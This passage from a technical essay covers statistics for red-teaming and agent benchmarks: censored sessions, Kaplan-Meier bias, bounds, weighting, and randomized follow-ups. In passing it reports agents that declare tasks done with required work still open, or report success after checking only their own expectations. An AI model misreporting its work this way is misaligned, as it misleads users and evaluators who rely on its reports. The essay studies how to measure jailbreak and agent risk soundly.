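In the opposite case, the attackers never give up, but at hour 2 the provider bans the accounts attacking easy targets. Only hard targets remain under attack, and 85% of them survive to hour 10. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of failure by hour 10 is 31% and the attack success rate is 26%, both far too low.

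| Who stops at hour 2 | True share broken by hour 10 | Kaplan-Meier | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Attackers on every hard target | 52% | 84% | 45% |
| Attackers on every easy target | 52% | 31% | 26% |
| Attackers on 60% of hard targets and 40% of easy ones | 52% | 58% | 37% |

The last row is probably closer to most real tests. Many sessions stop for ordinary reasons, and sessions on hard targets stop somewhat more often. In that row, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is only 5 points off, while the attack success rate is 15 points off. The error in the Kaplan-Meier estimate depends mainly on how much the stopped targets differ from the rest, whereas the error in the attack success rate depends on how many breaks would have occurred in the lost hours.

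If the judge is accurate, the attack success rate can only be too low, because every break counted really happened and further testing could only add more. The Kaplan-Meier estimate can be too high or too low, and a larger test would narrow its error bars without correcting the bias.

### Why tests stop early

*Dependent censoring based on copulas* (2021) gives a medical example of informative censoring, in which a patient leaves a study for reasons related to their health. In AI testing, the attacker, the provider, the agent or the infrastructure may stop a test, and the direction of the bias depends on which cases each of them removes.

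#### Attackers who give up or move on

Discouraged attackers give up on the targets that look hardest, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate overstates how many targets would break. A manager who moves the remaining hours to promising targets has the same effect. If every target in the example got five hours and only the easy ones then got five more, the Kaplan-Meier estimate would be 77%.

Nobody seems to have published figures on when and why red-teamers quit. The closest evidence comes from people doing ordinary technical work. METR timed contractors on its tasks and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, an earlier version of METR's time-horizon paper, that these bonuses rewarded contractors for guessing quickly or giving up early to move to tasks on which they expected to earn more. A bounty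 that pays only for successful jailbreaks creates much the same incentive.

#### Accounts that the provider bans

The bias from bans depends on what triggers them. If a provider's monitoring flags attacks that are making progress, bans remove easy targets and the Kaplan-Meier estimate of attack success is too low. If it flags accounts with many refused requests, bans remove attacks that are going badly and the estimate is too high. Banning every account after 20 queries would act as a fixed budget and cause no bias, provided time is counted in queries.

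Public evidence on this is even thinner than on quitting. He et al. mention the risk of suspension as a reason to count queries, but their experiments didn't include bans.

The right figure also depends on whether the ban is part of what we want to measure. For an attacker with only one account, a ban ends the attack, just as finishing a task ends an agent run, so the relevant figure in the mirror case is 26%, the share of targets that break before a ban. For an attacker who can open new accounts and continue, it is 52%.

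#### Agents that stop by themselves

The evidence is much better for agents, because benchmarks often record how each run ended. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients, with a limit of 150 actions. In 744 of the 1,053 incomplete runs, the agent declared itself finished while required work was still open, and only 219 runs reached the limit. Almost all the agents that quit had started the work.

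Whether to treat these runs as censored depends on the question. For a user who takes whatever the agent hands in, a run that ends with the work undone is an uncensored failure. Someone who wants to know what the agent could do if it kept going might treat the run's time to success as right-censored, but agents that stop because they are stuck probably had worse prospects than those still working.

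The first case, with "break" read as "solve", shows how much this could distort a comparison between agents. Suppose two agents are equally capable, solving half of the tasks at a rate of 0.2 per hour and the other half at 0.02. One works on every task for up to ten hours and solves 52%. The other does the same but quits the hard tasks at hour 2, and solves 45%. If an analyst treats the abandoned runs as independently censored, the second agent's estimated ten-hour success rate is 84%, well above the first agent's 52%.

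Agents differ widely in when they quit. *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark of physical tasks, let each agent declare when it was done. When Gemini and Jev wrongly declared that they were done, they had used a median of 19% and 15% of their budgets, respectively. Qwen, DeepSeek and Sol had used about 94% to 96%. The bias from censoring these runs could therefore vary greatly between models. Across all the models, 41 of 480 episodes fully succeeded, and agents ended another 238 themselves without full success.

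If the event is a fatal error instead of success, the bias still favours the agent. A stuck agent may have already made a fatal error or be about to make one, so treating its decision to quit as independent censoring underestimates the failure hazard.

Kwa and colleagues also classified 16 of 32 sampled o1 failures as premature abandonment, compared with 8 of 31 for an older GPT-4 model. They suggest that the difference may arise because o1 failed on harder tasks, or may just be a quirk of o1. The first explanation would fit the idea that agents quit when a task is difficult.

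Besides quitting because a task is hard, many agents seem to stop because they think they have finished. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave agents chains of 5 to 15 software requests and found that failing agents often stopped early and reported success, having checked the work only against their own expectations. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite submitted a partial file of 49 answers with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens left. An agent that stops by mistake might have succeeded with a little more work, so its chance of success could be at least as high as that of agents that continued.

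*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research runs that both ended with less than half of the API budget spent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The study attributes this to agents not realising how much they can do in a few hours. It also notes that on another benchmark, PostTrainBench, someone prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. This removes the early stops, but the results then measure an agent with a supervisor, and comparing them with other agents' results is fair only if those agents get the same help.

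Evaluators can also end runs that look stuck. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) has a detector that ends a run after repeated identical actions or errors. This rule is automatic, but it still selects runs that are unlikely to succeed. The benchmark scores these runs from their final state and keeps them in the total, along with runs that reached a resource limit. It records exactly one reason for each ending, so readers can separate the stuck runs from those that reached a limit.

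#### Runs that crash

Evaluators often leave out runs that crash, assuming that a crash has nothing to do with the agent. That assumption is reasonable if a data centre loses power, but less reasonable if the agent ran out of memory, because the agent's choices affect how much memory it needs.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* studied how computing resources affect agents' scores. According to a summary by ZenML, most of the tasks that crashed at the baseline resource allowance failed at every allowance, and raising it up to threefold barely changed success rates. Suppose 10 of 100 runs crash and 45 of the other 90 succeed. Leaving out the crashed runs gives a success rate of 50%. But if only one of them would have succeeded without crashing, the success rate would be 46% if none had crashed.

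Going from three times the baseline to no limit cut infrastructure errors by another 1.6 percentage points but raised success by almost 4. Avoided crashes can account for at most 1.6 of those points, so the limit must also have made some runs fail without crashing. No treatment of the crashed runs could recover that part of the gain. The summary's explanation is that some approaches, such as running memory-intensive tests, work only with generous resources.

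Rerunning a crashed task is also only a partial solution. If an agent sometimes picks an approach that uses too much memory and crashes, repeating the run until it doesn't crash selects for the agent's other approaches. *AGIBenchmark* reruns each infrastructure failure once and keeps both records, so readers can see how often this happened. But its infrastructure failures include runs that hit the time limit and left nothing to score, so long runs may get a second chance more often than short ones. METR also often needs to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing.

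### Failed human attempts in METR's task times

People's attempts at METR's tasks can be censored too. For the longer software tasks in the original suite, METR based its task times on 286 successful attempts out of about 460 and dropped the failures, including those where the person gave up.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons. Estimating how success rises with time on every task would take far more attempts than was practical for METR. And many people failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to a model, such as lacking the right expertise, getting bored or being interrupted.

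They also accept that keeping only the successes makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. To see how large the effect could be, suppose everyone works on a task until they finish or reach eight hours, the most METR paid for. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, treats people's times on the same task as log-normal, with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.78$ on the natural-log scale. If the true median is $m$ hours, the geometric mean of the successful times is

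$$m\,\exp\left(-\sigma\,\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}\right), \qquad z = \frac{\ln(8/m)}{\sigma},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

| True median time | Finish within 8 hours | Task length from successes only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

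The short tasks are almost unaffected, but the 16-hour task gets a rating only slightly longer than the 8-hour one. An agent that could do tasks of this length would then get a time horizon that is too short. (The effect on METR's published horizons is smaller than the last row suggests, because researchers estimate a task's length themselves when nobody has completed it.)

In a January note, METR confirms that using survival analysis would increase its estimates of task length. This method treats an unsuccessful attempt of $X$ hours as showing only that the task takes longer than $X$. Whether the estimates would be more accurate depends on why people stopped. If a contractor was interrupted, treating the attempt as censored is correct. If contractors left because the task looked long and another paid better, those who stayed were probably faster, and even the survival estimate would be too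 short. If the aim is to time a skilled person, attempts by people without the right expertise should be excluded, because they would make the task look too long. A contractor who submitted a quick wrong guess wasn't censored, because the attempt had ended in failure.

There is also an error in the opposite direction. METR argues in its March note that the estimated lengths of its longest tasks are probably too high, because the largest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The two errors partly cancel, and it isn't clear which is larger for the longest tasks.

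Failed attempts can also be used to measure human reliability. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* criticises METR for reporting horizons at fixed success rates instead of comparing AI models with how often people succeed at each task. But that comparison also depends on the failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of about 1.5 hours for their contractors, although METR paid the contractors to spend up to eight hours. They consider this figure artificially low because the contractors had an incentive to give up. An AI model compared with these contractors would therefore look better than it should.

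### Stopping rules that do no harm

A fixed budget is the simplest harmless rule. Everyone still unbroken at the limit stops there, so no selected group continues.

A fixed closing date also works, provided that when people join is unrelated to their skill. *How real is the random censorship model in medical studies?* (2017) points out that medical studies usually enrol patients at random times and end on a set date, which makes the stopping times independent of the failure times. A bounty programme with a closing date has the same structure, since people who join later have less time. But Anthropic, for example, announced prizes on the third day of its public demo. If the prizes drew in better attackers, the people who had the most time to attack were the weaker early joiners, and a Kaplan-Meier curve would understate the risk at long times.

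Testers can also agree to stop after a set number of breaks, which statisticians call Type II censoring. Suppose ten testers start together and all stop at the fourth jailbreak. The stopping time depends on when targets break, but the likelihood is the same as under a fixed budget, because the rule stops work on the six remaining targets at once and uses nothing about them except that they haven't broken.

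One small-sample problem remains. With a constant hazard $\lambda$ and a study that ends at break number $d$, the estimate of breaks divided by total hours averages

$$\frac{d}{d-1}\,\lambda,$$

which is a third too high when $d = 4$. The estimated average time to a break, total hours divided by breaks, has no such bias. With 50 breaks, the error in the hazard is only 2%.

In general, a stopping rule can use anything in the recorded break and stopping times, as long as it doesn't treat some unbroken targets differently because of signs that the analysis ignores. For example, it is harmless to stop every session if a week passes without a jailbreak. Abandoning a target after five flat refusals is a problem, even if a script applies the rule consistently, because a target that refuses flatly is probably harder to break than one that gives partial answers, and a table of times doesn't show which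 kind the script abandoned.

### Why the times alone can't reveal the problem

Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that no statistical test for informative censoring is possible if the data contain only the event times and the stopping times.

Each session has a time $T$ when the target would break and a time $C$ when testing would otherwise stop. We see only whichever comes first. From many sessions, we can work out the rate of breaks $r_T(t)$ and the rate of stops $r_C(t)$ at each time $t$ among sessions still running. Tsiatis uses these rates to construct two new times that are independent of each other, a break time with hazard $r_T$ and a stopping time with hazard $r_C$. This pair produces the same rates as the real one, and therefore the same distribution of observed data.

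So for every model with dependent risks, there is one with independent risks that fits the data equally well. As Tsiatis notes, researchers had sometimes been pleased to find that a model with independent risks matched their data, but such a match can't confirm that the risks are independent.

The case of the abandoned hard targets is an example. In model 1, half of the targets are hard, and the attackers abandon all of the hard ones at hour 2. In model 2, all targets are alike. Their hazard falls from 0.11 to 0.094 per hour over the first two hours and then jumps to 0.2. At hour 2, the attackers abandon a random 59% of the unbroken targets.

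| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke by hour 2 | 18% | 18% |
| Stopped at hour 2 | 48% | 48% |
| Broke between hours 2 and 10 | 27% | 27% |
| Unbroken at hour 10 | 7% | 7% |
| Would have broken by hour 10 if nobody had stopped | 52% | 84% |

The two models give these same totals and the same timing for every break. They differ only in what would have happened to the abandoned targets, which nobody observed. A Kaplan-Meier curve is correct under model 2 but badly wrong under model 1.

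An analyst might find the sudden jump in model 2 suspicious. That suspicion comes from experience of how attacks usually go, and the dependence need not leave such an obvious trace. Tsiatis gives a smoother example. With one set of numbers close to his, the probability that the break comes after $t$ and the stop after $c$ is

$$P(T>t,\ C>c) = e^{-0.1t-0.2c-0.02tc}.$$

The true hazard of a break is a constant 0.1 per hour, so 63% of targets would break within ten hours. The last term makes sessions that would break late more likely to stop early. Among the sessions still running, the rate of breaks is therefore $0.1+0.02t$, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate at hour 10 converges to 86%. The estimated hazard would rise steadily, which someone could easily mistake for attackers learning from experience.

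Extra information about each target can help, but only with further assumptions. Heckman and Honoré, in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989), give conditions under which the result no longer holds for proportional hazards and accelerated failure time models with covariates. According to *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (2025), all the methods in a recent review get a single estimate by restricting how event and stopping times can depend on each other. Those restrictions can't be checked from the recorded times alone. Someone would have to resume attacking some of the abandoned targets to tell the two models in the table apart.

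## Designs and corrections for informative stopping

We can't tell from the logged times whether stopping was informative, but we can use them to bound the bias it could have caused. If we analyse the data twice, first assuming that every session that stopped early would have reached a failure a moment later and then assuming that none of them ever would have, the true value must lie between the two results.

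### Worst-case bounds

In the two-type example, attackers abandon every hard target at hour 2. By hour 10 they have broken 45% of all targets and abandoned another 48%. The probability of a break by hour 10 is therefore between 45%, if none of the abandoned targets would have broken by then, and 93%, if all of them would have. The true figure of 52% and the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 84% both lie in that range.

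In general, let $D(t)$ be the share of sessions seen to break by time $t$, and $A(t)$ the share that stopped unbroken before $t$. Then

$$D(t) \;\le\; 1-S(t) \;\le\; D(t)+A(t).$$

The lower bound is the attack success rate. For the ten sessions, the chance of a break within ten hours is between 40% and 80%, and the median time to a break is at least 4 hours. These figures are still subject to sampling error because the test had only ten sessions.

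The gap between the bounds is the share of sessions that stopped early, so it doesn't depend on why they stopped. When attackers abandoned 60% of the hard targets and 40% of the easy ones, the Kaplan-Meier estimate was only 5 percentage points off, but the bounds were 37% and 80%. Choosing an earlier time narrows the bounds because fewer sessions have stopped by then, but testing more targets doesn't. For the ten sessions, the bounds are 30% and 50% at hour 4, and both are 10% at hour 2.

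We can also narrow the range if we are confident that the testers gave up only on targets that were harder than average, because the Kaplan-Meier estimate is then the upper bound. The range for the ten sessions becomes 40% to 57%. For the abandoned hard targets it becomes 45% to 84%, which is still wide.

Wide bounds can at least prevent a false conclusion. In the earlier example, an agent that quit its hard tasks at hour 2 seemed to have an 84% success rate, while an equally capable agent that kept working had 52%. The bounds for the first agent, 45% to 93%, include 52%, so these runs don't show which agent is better.

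### Varying the hazard after stopping

A sensitivity analysis fills in the space between the bounds. It assumes that a stopped session would have had $\psi$ times the hazard of the sessions still running, and repeats the calculation for several values of $\psi$. If a session stopped at time $s$, its chance of getting from there to time $t$ unbroken is

$$\left(\frac{\hat S(t)}{\hat S(s)}\right)^{\psi},$$

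where $\hat S$ is the ordinary Kaplan-Meier curve.

Among the ten sessions, two stopped at hour 2, two stopped at hour 5 and two lasted all ten hours. The Kaplan-Meier curve gives a 47.6% chance of surviving from hour 2 to hour 10 and a 66.7% chance from hour 5. The estimated share unbroken at hour 10 is therefore

$$\frac{2 + 2(0.476)^{\psi} + 2(0.667)^{\psi}}{10}.$$

The table shows the chance of a break within ten hours.

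| Hazard after stopping, relative to sessions still running | Ten sessions | All hard targets abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (attack success rate) | 40% | 45% |
| One tenth | 42% | 52% |
| Half | 50% | 72% |
| Equal (Kaplan-Meier) | 57% | 84% |
| Double | 67% | 91% |
| Immediate break | 80% | 93% |

The attack success rate and the Kaplan-Meier estimate correspond to different values of $\psi$, so an analyst who reports either one has chosen a value, perhaps without realising it.

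It's easy to choose too narrow a range. In the last column, halving and doubling the hazard gives 72% to 91%, which misses the true 52%. The correct factor there is one tenth, because the hard targets break at 0.02 per hour and the easy ones still under attack break at 0.2. The recorded times contain no evidence for this factor, so the range has to come from another source, such as an earlier campaign in which someone resumed work on abandoned targets.

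We can also ask how much the stopped sessions would have to differ from the others to change a decision. Suppose a company will release its model only if at most half of sessions like these would break within ten hours. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is 57%, so the model fails. It would pass if the stopped sessions had no more than about half the hazard of the others, and people who know the testers can argue about whether that is plausible.

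### Weighting the sessions that continued

If the log records why sessions stopped, we may be able to get a single estimate instead of a range. *Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting* gives extra weight to sessions that continued, so that they also represent similar sessions that stopped. Each weight is one divided by the session's chance of continuing, so a session with a one-in-five chance counts five times.

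Suppose attackers start on 1,000 targets, half easy and half hard, and at hour 2 they abandon a random half of the unbroken hard ones.

| | Easy | Hard | Total, unweighted | Total, hard targets counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken at hour 2 | 335 | 480 | 815 | |
| Still under attack after hour 2 | 335 | 240 | 575 | 815 |
| Unbroken at hour 10 | 68 | 205 | 273 | 478 |

The plain Kaplan-Meier estimate multiplies survival to hour 2 (815 of 1,000) by later survival among the targets still under attack (273 of 575). This gives 39% unbroken, or 61% broken. The sample after hour 2 has too few hard targets, so the estimated hazard for that period is too high. Giving each remaining hard target a weight of 2 restores the original mix. The weighted estimate is 478 of 1,000 targets unbroken, or 52% broken, which is correct.

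For a full curve, let $G_i(t)$ be the probability that session $i$ would not have stopped before time $t$, given its recorded history, and let $w_i(t) = 1/G_i(t)$. The weighted Kaplan-Meier estimate replaces each count with a sum of weights:

$$\hat S_w(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{broke at}\ t_j} w_i(t_j)}{\sum_{i\ \text{at risk at}\ t_j} w_i(t_j)}\right).$$

The weights can change as a session goes on. Wang, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes*, build $G$ from a hazard of stopping that depends on everything recorded so far. This is the usual survival calculation with stopping as the event. For example, suppose 30% of the sessions that have met only flat refusals stop at the end of each hour. Such a session has a $0.7^3 = 34\%$ chance of still running after three hours, and if it is still running,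 it gets a weight of $1/0.34 = 2.9$.

#### What the weights require

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) states two conditions for weights of this kind. Stopping must be independent of the event time given the recorded information, and every case must have at least some minimum chance of continuing.

In practice, the log has to include whatever made people stop, because a rough indication of it corrects only part of the error. Suppose the attackers in the example recognise hard targets by instinct, and the log contains only a warning sign that appears on 80% of the hard targets and 20% of the easy ones. Weights based on that sign lower the estimate from 61% to 58%, which removes only about a third of the error.

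If the attackers abandon all the hard targets at hour 2, no hard targets remain to be given extra weight, even if the reasons for stopping were recorded perfectly. A script that drops every target after five flat refusals creates the same problem. Its rule is known exactly, but no target with five refusals continues. If the script instead dropped four out of five such targets at random, the fifth could be given a weight of 5 to represent them all.

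A very small chance of continuing meets the condition but gives a noisy estimate. With 240 of the 480 hard targets still under attack, uncertainty about how many hard targets break after hour 2 adds a standard error of about 1 percentage point to the overall estimate. With only 5 still under attack, each of them would have a weight of 96 and the standard error would be about 8 points.

Known probabilities of observing each case are safer to use than estimated ones. *Conformal prediction regions for dependent censored lifetimes* (2026) proves that its prediction regions have the promised coverage at any sample size if the weights use the true probabilities and these are all positive. Estimating the probabilities adds error.

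One protection is to combine the weights with a model of the event times. *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2022) does this for lower bounds on survival times. Its bounds are approximately correct if the analyst estimates either the stopping process or the event times well, a property called double robustness. This protection is limited because both models may leave out the same thing, such as a tester's hunch that nobody wrote down.

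### A lower bound on the time to an unsafe response

Testers who set the budgets themselves don't need to estimate the weights. Davidov and colleagues use this to predict a prompt's time-to-unsafe-sampling, their name for the number of responses up to and including the first unsafe one. For each new prompt $X$, they want a lower bound $\hat L(X)$ on this number that holds for, say, 90% of prompts.

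The method starts with a model, trained on other prompts, that predicts quantiles of the failure time. If the model's 10% quantile for a prompt is 50, it predicts a 10% chance of an unsafe response before the 50th. The predictions may be badly wrong, so the method checks them on a separate set of $n$ calibration prompts.

Write $\hat q_\tau(X_i)$ for the predicted quantile at level $\tau$, $C_i$ for the prompt's budget, and $\tilde T_i$ for the smaller of its failure time and its budget. A calibration prompt counts in the check only if its budget is at least as large as the predicted quantile. The estimated share of prompts that fail too early is

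$$\hat\alpha(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\tilde T_i < \hat q_\tau(X_i) \le C_i\}}{P\big(\hat q_\tau(X_i) \le C_i \mid X_i\big)}.$$

The numerator is 1 if the prompt had a large enough budget and failed before the predicted quantile, and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the known probability that the prompt would get such a budget. The method then picks the largest $\tau$ for which the estimate is at most 10% at $\tau$ and at every lower level, and uses the corresponding quantile as the bound.

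For example, take 1,000 calibration prompts. Half have a predicted quantile of 20 responses, and all of those get 20. The other half have a predicted quantile of 200, and a random 50 of those get 200 while the rest get none. Suppose 40 of the first group and 6 of the second fail too early. The estimate is

$$\frac{40\times 1 + 6\times 10}{1{,}000} = 10\%,$$

which just meets the target. Counting the untested prompts as safe would give 4.6%. Leaving them out without any weights would give 46 out of 550, or 8.4%. The test takes at most 20,000 responses, whereas testing every prompt up to its quantile could take 110,000.

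#### Which prompts get a budget

Davidov and colleagues give each prompt either a full budget (its predicted quantile at a preset level, capped at a maximum $M$) or no budget at all, because responses beyond the quantile wouldn't affect the estimate and stopping short of it would waste the responses already drawn. They choose each prompt's chance $\pi_i$ of a full budget to minimize the average weight, $1/\pi_i$, within the total budget.

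If no probability reaches its limit of 1, the solution has $\pi_i$ inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses prompt $i$ would need. Suppose half the prompts would need 25 responses and half would need 400, and the budget is an average of 40 responses per prompt. The best probabilities are then 64% and 16%, which give an average weight of 3.9. A simpler rule that aims for the same expected number of responses on every prompt gives probabilities of 100% and 10%, and an average weight of 5.5.

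Large weights also weaken the formal guarantee. If no weight exceeds $\gamma$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data,

$$P\big(T \ge \hat L(X)\big) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

This guarantee holds for any language model, any distribution of prompts and any quantile model, however inaccurate, but it can be loose. With about 20,000 calibration prompts, a largest weight of 10, a 90% target and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula guarantees only 72% coverage. Even if every weight were 1, it would guarantee only 87%.

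#### Thirty million responses

In practice the coverage was much closer to the target. Davidov and colleagues first simulated 100,000 prompts, 90% of which had a high chance of producing an unsafe output. The uncalibrated model missed the 90% coverage target. The simplest allocation, which drew each budget at random regardless of the prompt, had coverage that was far too low at small budgets and too high at large ones. The optimised allocation's coverage stayed close to 90% and varied least between runs.

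They then used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences for measuring toxic output. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, completed the first half of each sentence, and an automated classifier called Detoxify labelled each completion as toxic or not. The whole experiment took about 30 million responses.

The paper checks a bound on a test prompt by drawing as many responses as the bound specifies, up to 2,400. The uncalibrated model and the simplest allocation sometimes gave bounds above 2,400, and if all 2,400 responses were safe, the check couldn't show whether the bound held. For these two methods, the paper reports worst-case limits on coverage, counting every such prompt as a miss for the lower limit and as a success for the upper limit.

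The uncalibrated model's bounds were lower than necessary here. The simplest allocation gave invalid bounds at small budgets. The optimised allocation kept coverage near 90% at every budget, and its bounds rose above the uncalibrated ones as the budget grew.

The cap limits how informative such bounds can be about rare failures. A prompt whose responses each have a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe has a 10% quantile of about 105,000 responses. With a cap below 2,400, its bound would be correct but far too low, and the prompt could not look safer than one that fails once in 23,000 responses.

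The stated budgets also cover only calibration. Training the quantile model took 500 responses for each of almost 50,000 prompts, or about 25 million of the 30 million responses. A team with a budget of ten responses per prompt would need another source of training data.

Davidov and colleagues list further limits. The 90% coverage is an average over all prompts. Coverage could be much lower among the prompts with the highest bounds, so a developer can't pick those out and assume that 90% of their bounds hold. The guarantee also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, and the experiment treats the toxicity classifier's labels as correct.

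#### Why the budget can't follow the outputs

The method allows responses to the same prompt to depend on each other in any way, so it could in principle apply to an attacker who adapts. But the budget must not depend on the responses, so a tester can't increase the budget for a prompt because its first few outputs looked worrying.

Suppose half of the prompts are fragile and half are sturdy, but nobody can tell them apart in advance. By response 100, 60% of the fragile prompts and 2% of the sturdy ones will have produced an unsafe response, an average of 31%. The tester first draws ten responses to every prompt. None are unsafe, but all the fragile prompts and none of the sturdy ones produce borderline content. The tester then continues to 100 responses only for the fragile prompts.

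An analysis based on the prompts alone would put each prompt's chance of being continued at one in two, so it would give every continued prompt a weight of 2. It would estimate the failure share as $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 2 = 60\%$, almost double the true figure. This is the same mistake as abandoning every hard target and spending the extra effort on the easy ones.

### Budgets that react during a test

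Ignoring the first ten responses when allocating the next ninety seems wasteful. *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026), by Feldman and Romano of the same group, addresses this problem. It proposes DAPRO, a method for allocating the budget dynamically across multi-turn conversations.

A budget can react without biasing the estimate if the tester uses what happened so far to set the odds of continuing, and then lets chance decide. The weights must use the same odds. In the example, the tester might continue 90% of the prompts with borderline content and 10% of the others. The weights are then 1.11 and 10, and the estimated failure share is

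$$0.5\times0.9\times0.6\times\frac{1}{0.9} \;+\; 0.5\times0.1\times0.02\times\frac{1}{0.1} = 31\%,$$

which is correct.

Half of the prompts continue under this plan, so it takes about as much effort as continuing a random half. It is more precise because most of the effort goes where failures are likely. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the random half. The estimate is valid because prompts that look safe still have some chance of continuing. If that chance were zero, the estimate would miss any failures among them.

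If the tester makes several decisions during a session, the probabilities of continuing multiply. A conversation that had a one-in-two chance of continuing after turn 5 and again after turn 10 has a weight of 4 from then on. Weights can grow quickly in long sessions, so a few decision points may work better than one after every turn.

#### Continuing runs that users stopped

Maor Lotan and colleagues apply random continuation to agents at work. Their method, PROBE, predicts an upper bound on how many interactions an agent will need to complete a task. Tasks arrive one at a time. If a user stops a run before the agent succeeds, it is unclear whether the bound was right. The organisation can resume a random selection of these runs in a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can't affect the user's work.

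A user may stop a run because the agent looks stuck. If every stopped run has a known chance of being randomly selected and resumed, the resumed runs represent the rest, so no one has to record and model each user's reasons for stopping.

PROBE compares its bounds with the outcomes and adjusts later bounds accordingly. Suppose it resumes a run with probability $\pi$. If the run turns out to exceed its bound, that miss counts as $1/\pi$ misses, to allow for the ones nobody sees. Counting this way is right on average but noisy, because many rounds give 0 and a few give a large number. PROBE therefore adds a model's estimate $\rho$ of the chance of a miss:

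$$\tilde e = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{resumed and missed}\}}{\pi} + \rho\left(1-\frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{resumed}\}}{\pi}\right).$$

The last term averages to zero whatever the value of $\rho$, so a bad model adds no bias.

Suppose the true chance of a miss is 10% and one run in four is resumed. With an accurate $\rho$ of 0.1, a run that isn't resumed counts as 0.1, a resumed run that stays within its bound counts as −0.3, and a resumed run that misses counts as 3.7. With a poor $\rho$ of 0.3, the values are 0.3, −0.9 and 3.1. Both sets average 0.1 across runs, but the variance is 0.36 with the accurate $\rho$ and 0.48 with the poor one. The weights alone give a variance of 0.39, so a poor model can make the estimate noisier than using no model.

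The experiments cover software engineering, document retrieval and instruction following. In the last two, each test used 1,000 tasks with an average budget of 25 interactions per task. PROBE's coverage was close to the 90% target in the software and retrieval tests. A version with weights but no model was valid, but its upper bounds were higher than necessary.

These experiments had no earlier user runs, so they didn't test the case where people stop for their own reasons. PROBE adapts only between tasks, so the odds for a task can depend on how earlier tasks went and how long the user ran this one, but not on what the agent did in this run. A guarantee about the number of interactions relies on an accurate check of whether the agent succeeded, and Maor Lotan and colleagues acknowledge that this check may be wrong.

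### Designing the stops

The simplest way to apply this to red-teaming is to set each session's time limit at random. Suppose a company can't spend 40 hours on each of 100 targets. It could give 20 random targets up to 40 hours and the other 80 up to 5. The total is at most 1,200 hours instead of 4,000, and the ordinary Kaplan-Meier curve is valid up to hour 40. After hour 5, the curve depends on at most 20 sessions, so its error bars will be wide.

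Testers who know they have 40 hours may start more slowly than those who know they have 5, so it is better to tell everyone that they have at least 5 hours and reveal the lottery result at hour 5. The company could also hold the lottery itself at hour 5, among the targets still unbroken. In the two-type example, about 64 of the 100 targets would be unbroken then, and 20 of them could continue. If the 20 were drawn at the start instead, about 7 would already have been broken by hour 5, leaving only 13 to show what happens later.

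Setting time budgets by lottery works only if testers keep to them. A tester with a 40-hour budget can still lose interest after 10, and a bounty for successful jailbreaks rewards moving on to an easier target. Paying for hours worked removes that incentive, though it may attract people who put in the hours without much effort.

#### Following up abandoned sessions

When people do quit, a follow-up on a small random sample can repair most of the damage. Return to the 1,000 targets and suppose attackers abandon all 480 of the unbroken hard ones at hour 2. The company picks 48 of these at random and pays someone to attack each for the remaining eight hours or until it breaks. About 7 of them will break. Each one stands for ten abandoned targets, so the estimated number broken is

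$$452 + 7\times10 = 522 \text{ out of } 1{,}000,$$

or 52%. The sample of 48 contributes a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the answer is roughly 47% to 57%. The worst-case bounds were 45% to 93%. The extra work comes to at most 384 hours, a tenth of what continuing every abandoned session could take.

The sample has to be random. If a manager picks the 48 sessions that look most promising, multiplying their breaks by ten will overstate the risk. The manager can give promising sessions a higher probability of being picked, provided someone records the probabilities and the analysis uses them.

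It also matters who does the follow-up. If the first tester gave up for lack of ideas, a colleague with new ones may succeed where the first tester never would have. The result then describes two people attacking the target in turn, which may be closer to a real attack but is not what the rest of the curve measures. For agents, the follow-up should restart from a saved copy of the run, with the same files, conversation and settings.

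Some follow-up sessions will probably end early too. If 12 of the 48 do, they represent 120 of the original targets. The lower bound assumes that none of these would break and the upper bound assumes that all would, so the bounds are 12 percentage points apart, compared with 48 for the original bounds.

#### What to record

Menon and Cheng's method of discounting successes for effort requires the number of queries for each request and the query limit. To handle informative stopping, the log also needs to record how and why each session ended.

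| What to record for each session | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Target, request and tester | Comparing like with like, and resampling related sessions together |
| Effort so far in queries, hours, tokens and money | Changing the clock later |
| Time of each suspected break, and whether a person confirmed it | Treating false alarms as censored |
| Budget, and how and when someone set it | Separating planned stops from unplanned ones |
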